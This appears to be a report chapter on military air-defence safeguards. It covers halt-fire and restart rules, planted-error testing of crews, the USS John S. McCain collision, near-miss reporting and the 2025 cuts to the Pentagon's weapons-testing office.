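The first rule should halt fire after any engagement that conflicts with what is known about the positions of a force's own aircraft and ships. A conflict could be a friendly position report from the target's location, a distress call, or a friendly jet that disappears as a missile hits. On the Gettysburg, the lawyer's observation and the radio call would each have triggered this rule at 23:25. The computer should compare targets with friendly positions automatically, so that the rule does not depend on one person noticing a conflict.

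An unusual rate of fire is harder to define. Suppose a ship under frequent attack engages a target every 20 minutes on average, at random intervals. The chance of three or more engagements in any ten-minute period is 1.4 per cent. Halting fire at three engagements would cause about one false halt every two six-hour nights, and halting at four would cause about one every 16 nights. But a real attack by 20 missiles would trigger either limit when the ship most needed to fire.

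A better check would compare the number of engagements with the number of threats detected by a second kind of sensor, which must be independent of the first. Firing would then stop after three shots with no confirmed missile, but not after 20 shots at 20 confirmed missiles.

The third rule applies when a key source of identification fails. Suppose one in 20 unidentified tracks near the carrier is hostile, hostile aircraft never answer an IFF query, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 2 per cent of the time when the ship's IFF set is working. Silence then raises the chance that a track is hostile from 5 to 72 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the ship's set cannot receive replies, silence raises it only to about 20 per cent. An officer who did not know about this possible fault would still put the chance at 72 per cent, which is far too high.

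| Trigger | What stops | What may continue | What must happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engagement contradicts the friendly picture | Missile fire at aircraft and unconfirmed missiles | Fire at missiles confirmed by two kinds of sensor | The force accounts for every friendly aircraft in the area |
| Engagements outnumber independently detected threats | Automatic fire by that unit | Individually approved shots and last-second defence | An officer explains the extra engagements |
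| IFF, Link 16 or an important radar fails | Shots that depend on the missing information | Shots supported by other evidence | The equipment passes a test with a known friendly aircraft |

The third rule could be risky for a ship with equipment as unreliable as the Gettysburg's. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, and a complete halt to firing would have left the group badly exposed. But the crew could have kept firing at clearly identified threats while checking unknown tracks with the carrier. If a ship triggers this rule every night, its commanders should also reconsider whether it can safely lead the group's air defence.

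### Who may restart

Anyone who sees strong evidence of a mistake should be able to call a halt, but only a named person should be able to lift it. That person should not be the officer whose decision led to the halt. Choosing someone by rank alone does not ensure this. The cruiser Gettysburg was its group's air defence command, so a rule referring the matter to the air defence commander could have sent it back to the same room. The admiral on the carrier, or a deputy on another ship, would have been more independent.

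Before lifting the halt, that person should check that every unit has acknowledged the retraction and that the suspected fault has been repaired or isolated. If the cause is still unknown, the ship does not necessarily have to stop fighting. The commander could move air defence to another ship or keep requiring individual approval before firing on each aircraft. The order to restart should state which limits still apply, since crews may otherwise assume that all of them have been lifted.

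If the named person does not answer within a few minutes, a deputy should have the same authority. If neither answers, the halt should stay in place, with its exceptions for self-defence, because automatically restoring full firing authority would allow the system to resume fire before anyone had confirmed that the problem was fixed.

### What trading halts can teach

Stock exchanges use similar rules. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. At 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. These halts give people time to find out whether a price reflects real news or a malfunction. Even a short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices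 then began to recover.

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such protection against its own software on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran an old program that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost over $460 million.

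Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the faulty program too. A missile crew could make a similar mistake by reloading software or changing identification settings during an engagement. It is safer to stop the affected function first, then test a repair before using it on every unit. Knight also received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but it had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Some of the Gettysburg's crew likewise knew about its IFF faults, but the operators who needed the information did not.

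The comparison fails in an important way because a trading halt stops all buyers and sellers, while a suspension rule stops only one side in a battle. An enemy could jam Link 16 to trigger the rule about lost equipment, launch decoys to raise the rate of fire, or imitate a pilot shouting "Stop shooting at us", then attack during the pause. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone.

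People can change their behavior in response to a known limit even when there is no enemy. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading when prices fell past a set limit, then dropped it within days. Many analysts thought the rule had encouraged traders to sell quickly before trading stopped. This is another reason to keep military thresholds secret and to change them from time to time.

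Stop orders need authentication, such as a code that changes daily, because secrecy will not stop an enemy from sending false calls. But a pilot with a missile seconds away may not have time to give the code. The ship could let an unauthenticated call block fire at one track for ten seconds and require an authenticated order to suspend fire across the group. It should accept only one unauthenticated block per track, or an enemy could keep renewing it. The exception for confirmed missiles should always apply, so that a false call can't disable the ship's last defences.

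## Testing the protocol and learning from near misses

Testers have to plant errors to find out whether measures like those the Navy took after the Gettysburg shootdown have raised the share of errors a crew catches. They need cases where they already know the right answer, and real errors are rare and often discovered only after an accident.

### Planting errors in exercises

A small team from outside the crew prepares the errors before the exercise. They might label an airliner as a fighter, remove a friendly jet's IFF reply, move a track number to another aircraft or list a school as a barracks. Software mixes these errors with ordinary cases and records whether the reviewer rejected each one, how long the decision took and which evidence the reviewer opened. The crew learns which cases contained errors after the exercise.

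Airports have tested baggage screeners this way since the 1990s. A program called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Because this happens during normal work, it can reveal problems that a yearly exam would miss. In 2016 Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed four months of these records and found that screeners caught fewer threats on long shifts with many bags. On busy shifts the decline appeared within the first ten minutes.

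Planted errors can also train people. In a 2007 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave participants short bursts of searches with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The participants then missed fewer rare targets. A missile crew could try a similar five-minute drill at the start of each watch, though it would probably also cause more false alarms.

A planted image tests only the person at the screen. In 2015, undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches. A military protocol also needs full rehearsals, in which a wrong label crosses a data link, someone on another ship has to challenge it, and the retraction has to reach every unit.

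Both kinds of test should include plenty of correct outputs, because a crew that rejects every output would catch all the planted errors but let every missile through in a war.

Planted errors can be dangerous if they reach live systems, as the test data behind the 1979 nuclear false alarm did. Testers should use a simulator or disconnect the launchers, and give each false track a hidden tag that makes the launch circuit reject it. After the test, they should count the false tracks to confirm they removed them all. For target lists, they should plant errors only in a copy of the database, since the real one supplies hundreds of other systems.

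### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a crew catches all 60 planted errors. A crew with a true miss rate of 4.9 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, because (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 ÷ n after n trials without a miss.

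| Errors planted | Upper limit if the crew misses none | If it misses one | If it misses three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Showing that a crew misses fewer than one error in 100 therefore takes about 300 planted errors, and the crew must catch all of them. Other decisions need much less evidence. In the earlier example, where delay made half of the real threats impossible to stop, the review gate did more good than harm if reviewers caught more than 44 per cent of errors. Catching 14 of 20 planted errors would give 95 per cent confidence that their true rate is above 49 per cent, which is enough to justify the gate.

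These limits assume that the trials are independent. Giving six errors to each of ten crews provides less information than 60 independent trials, because a weak crew will tend to miss several of its six. If the correlation between results within a crew is 0.2, the 60 errors are equivalent to 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2), or 30, independent trials. Testing 60 versions of the same mistake would also show very little about how crews handle other mistakes.

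The number of ordinary cases also matters, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If testers plant one error in every 100 cases, they need 6,000 cases to plant 60 errors. At 30 minutes per review, that takes 3,000 hours. Testing a gate that receives only cases selected by a trigger takes less time. If one in five of those cases is normally wrong, testers can include 60 errors with 300 cases and 150 hours of review.

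### Why exercises can overstate performance

Crews usually know when an exercise has begun, and may also know what kind of attack to expect. *Machine Failing* cites an audit of the Aegis system that was published three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 but was based on interviews held before the shootdown. In the sea tests, threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left just before each test began. Crews could work out roughly when the attack would come, from which direction and with what. Tests at the manufacturer's site on land could not include firing real missiles, and the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one on ships.

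Outsiders should choose the timing and type of each error in an exercise, and some exercises should contain no attack. Crews should take some of the tests while tired, short of people and working with a broken IFF set or data link. Even then, exercises can't reproduce the fear of being hit, so crews may perform better than they would in combat. They may also perform worse, because sailors who know that nobody will die may try less hard. Exercise results are most reliable for comparisons, such as one display against another or the same crews before and after a software update.

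### Listing how an approval can fail

Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her view of safety as a control problem, is a way to find others. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who controls what and what information comes back, and ask how each command could cause a loss. Finally, they look for why someone might give a harmful command, or why the equipment might not carry out a command it receives.

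For a review gate, the command is "approve fire at this track".

| Failure | Example | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody approves fire at a real missile | The case is waiting behind 12 others | Insert an urgent threat into a full queue |
| Wrong | The reviewer approves fire at an airliner | The screen leaves out a second IFF reading | Plant an airliner labelled hostile |
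| Too early or too late | The approval arrives after the track number has moved to another aircraft | The computer stored only the number | Reassign the number during the review |
| Cut short | The approval lapses while the ship's missile is in flight | The timer started before launch | Plant a distant target with a long missile flight |
| Lasts too long | The approval still stands after the aircraft has identified itself as friendly | The new reply did not cancel it | Send a friendly reply just after approval |

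The fourth row shows a weakness in the earlier proposal that approvals lapse after 60 seconds. If the ship's computer also needed a valid approval to keep guiding the missile, a lapse during flight could let a real attacker survive. The lapse should block new launches but leave guidance running until somebody orders the missile destroyed. Reviewers can find this problem in a few minutes with a table, but it could take years to appear in operations.

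Larwood and colleagues also describe failures specific to AI advice. A recommendation may change too often, make no sense to the operator or take too long to understand. After this happens a few times, the operator may start ignoring the system or, worse, accepting its advice without understanding it. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. A reviewer who approves 200 consecutive cases in four seconds each probably needs a smaller workload or a better screen.

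In Leveson's account, analysts used STPA on the American ballistic missile defence system in the 2000s and found so many ways it could launch by accident that testing and deployment were delayed by six months. Leveson invented the method, and a longer list of hazards doesn't prove that a system became safer. STPA also gives no probabilities. It works best for choosing which errors to plant in an exercise that measures how often people miss them.

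### Four minutes on the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain accidentally transferred steering control from one touchscreen console to the next. Less than four minutes later, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the busy strait east of Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Control of a missile launcher can pass between consoles in the same way.

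NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) summarises the American transportation safety board's findings on the McCain collision. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed. To share the work, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls at the neighbouring console. At 05:20:39 the steering moved there too, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. The helmsman found that his controls did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console.

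The rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. When the crew tried to slow down, only the left engine slowed because the two throttles were not linked, and the turn became sharper. The mismatch lasted more than a minute before anyone noticed, although Soule points out in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* that such ships show engine speed on displays visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

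Pressing a large red button would have returned the steering to the helmsman, and the board concluded that doing so would probably have prevented the collision, according to the list of findings reproduced by PassageMaker. But the helmsman thought the button sent control to the stern, and the officer in charge of the watch skipped that step because she believed the system was already in manual mode.

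The ship also had an interlock that could have stopped the accidental transfer. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at two stations had to act before steering control could move between them. Sanchez usually ran the ship in a backup mode that let any station take control alone. He thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and other captains had told him they preferred it too. An inspector who checked only whether the interlock existed would have missed that the crew usually ran the ship without it.

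The crew's training was inadequate. The sailor at the second console was on loan from the USS Antietam, which had a different system. The McCain's qualification standard did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of control, and the written procedures did not explain how to do one. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the sailor at the second console reported not sleeping at all that night.

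The tanker's crew could do little to correct the mistake. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, records that the tanker's master called the destroyer at about 05:21 and got no answer. His crew assumed the destroyer would pass safely ahead.

The American board found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to the weak training and procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely. An instructor could have exposed both problems in harbour with a planted error, simply by moving the steering to another console without warning and timing how long the crew took to get it back.

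After the collision, the Navy asked its crews about the controls. They most often asked for physical throttles, Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He called the touchscreen system "just overly complex". A sailor can see and feel the position of a lever, so mismatched throttles are much harder to overlook. The Navy planned to install the first set of physical throttles in the summer of 2020 and eventually to replace the touchscreen throttles on every destroyer that had them.

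### Asking users too late

The survey came about a decade after the Navy ordered the system. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this sequence is a common cause of military accidents. Under the traditional "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

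Ding describes three results. Controls are confusing because the designers never watched anyone use them under stress. Nobody discovers how crews will actually operate the equipment, as happened with the Patriot's clock at Dhahran. Testers find other faults too late to fix them. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, said of one early Patriot interface that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers had to use it. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis, recalled that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with his team in one meeting of a few hours.

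This explanation differs from Charles Perrow's, in which accidents come from interactions that nobody could foresee. Here the danger was predictable, and some people had noticed it. Replacing levers with touchscreens went against existing Defense Department standards, and the developers had not consulted the Navy's own human-factors specialists. Sailors already switched off the touchscreens at times to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

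Ding also disagrees with those who think crew culture matters most. A rested, experienced crew might have recovered the McCain's steering, but poor manuals would have made that hard. High-reliability researchers consider the freedom to work around procedures a strength, but on the McCain it also removed a safeguard.

His positive example is the August 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works with users to develop programs in small steps, supplied the flight-scheduling tool. When the tool had trouble handling the number of flights, the team consulted users and made several fixes within 12 hours.

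The evidence supports Ding's account of how these faults arose better than it supports a general law. He studied three accidents and one success, so the cases can't show how often waterfall projects are safe or how often step-by-step projects fail. A scheduling error in Kabul would have done less harm than a missile fired at an airliner, and Ding doubts that constant updates suit nuclear command systems. The safety board attributed the McCain accident mainly to poor training and oversight. Still, early user testing costs little compared with refitting a fleet. If software changes often, the catch rate measured on the old version may no longer apply, so testers should repeat a short set of planted errors after every update that affects identification or firing.

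### What a near-miss report should contain

A near miss is an error that could have led to a wrongful or missed engagement but did not. On 25 March 2003, two days after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Eight days later a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White in his F/A-18. Pilots had long complained that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft, so the Army had warnings well before the first death.

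A report that reads "track misidentified, corrected" is almost useless to another crew. A useful one records:

- the track's history, including its IFF replies and every change of label, with times
- what each person's screen showed and what they believed at that moment
- known equipment faults and the software version
- who noticed the mistake, and from what evidence
- how many seconds and which safeguards remained
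- which other units could have the same fault

The fourth and fifth items show whether the protocol worked or the unit was lucky. The protocol worked if a review gate caught the error with two minutes left. But if the error was caught only because a lawyer happened to glance at the right screen ten seconds before launch, every planned safeguard had failed, and the unit should respond almost as seriously as it would to a shootdown.

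Near misses also happen more often than accidents, so they can show sooner whether a new rule works. If a rule cuts wrongful engagements from one every five years to one every ten, commanders may need decades to notice. If near misses fall from 40 a year to 20, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but it could mean that people have stopped reporting. Computers should therefore log every hostile label that somebody later reverses, so that analysts can compare logged reversals with reported ones. If the log shows 50 reversals and crews reported ten, the reporting rate is 20 per cent.

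### Why people keep quiet

Reporting a mistake can end a career. Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018, and the Navy dismissed the McCain's top officers. According to Ding, it held nobody accountable for the software's development. He also says that serving officers usually run military inquiries and tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The official report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built the Aegis system. Sailors who expect the same treatment have good reason not to report that a console misled them.

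People may also mistake a near miss for a success. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged managers much the same whether their projects had succeeded or had only escaped failure by luck. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a report about a weapon's blind spots would be valuable to an enemy. A programme office may also fear that bad news will cost it funding.

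Civil aviation has reduced the fear of punishment for reporting mistakes. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A military version should have the same exceptions, so that protection for honest near-miss reports can't be used to hide an attack that killed civilians.

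### What a shared repository could add

The American aviation reporting system grew partly out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for telling other airlines.

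Military units have the same problem. Suppose an IFF fault appears once every 200 months of a ship's operation. The crew of one ship would see it about once in 17 years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Analysts with reports from 50 ships would see three cases a year. Patriot and Aegis crews have both had trouble with IFF, but Navy crews are unlikely to read Army maintenance reports.

The repository proposed in the Senate committee's June draft could fill this gap if each report had an owner and a deadline for a reply. Without these, a warning could stall as the 2019 note about the Minab school did. To preserve secrecy, only a small group of analysts should see the full technical record, but every affected crew should quickly get a short warning, such as "do not rely on a missing Mode 5 reply after this update".

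### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York, a radar-guided air defence gun. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

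GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised civilian posts in the office:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a larger starting figure of 126. The testing office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's table, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four as the office regained staff. The cuts also ended support from an outside institute that managed the test data, and the remaining staff had trouble accessing the data for roughly two months.

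The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about delay. At Dhahran, corrected software arrived a day after the missile struck, so slow approval of a good repair can kill people too. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter, auditors warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Reviewers can allow for an unreliable sensor only if someone has tested it and told them about the problem.

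*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website by the end of July. The law already lets the office keep classified details in a separate version, so it can publish reports without revealing exact weaknesses that could help an enemy. The office's workload may also grow. The Senate's June draft would have made it responsible for testing autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

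Congress has started to respond. The negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has one section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on a repository for test data. If the office's own staff can search that repository, losing a contractor would no longer cut them off from the results they are supposed to check.
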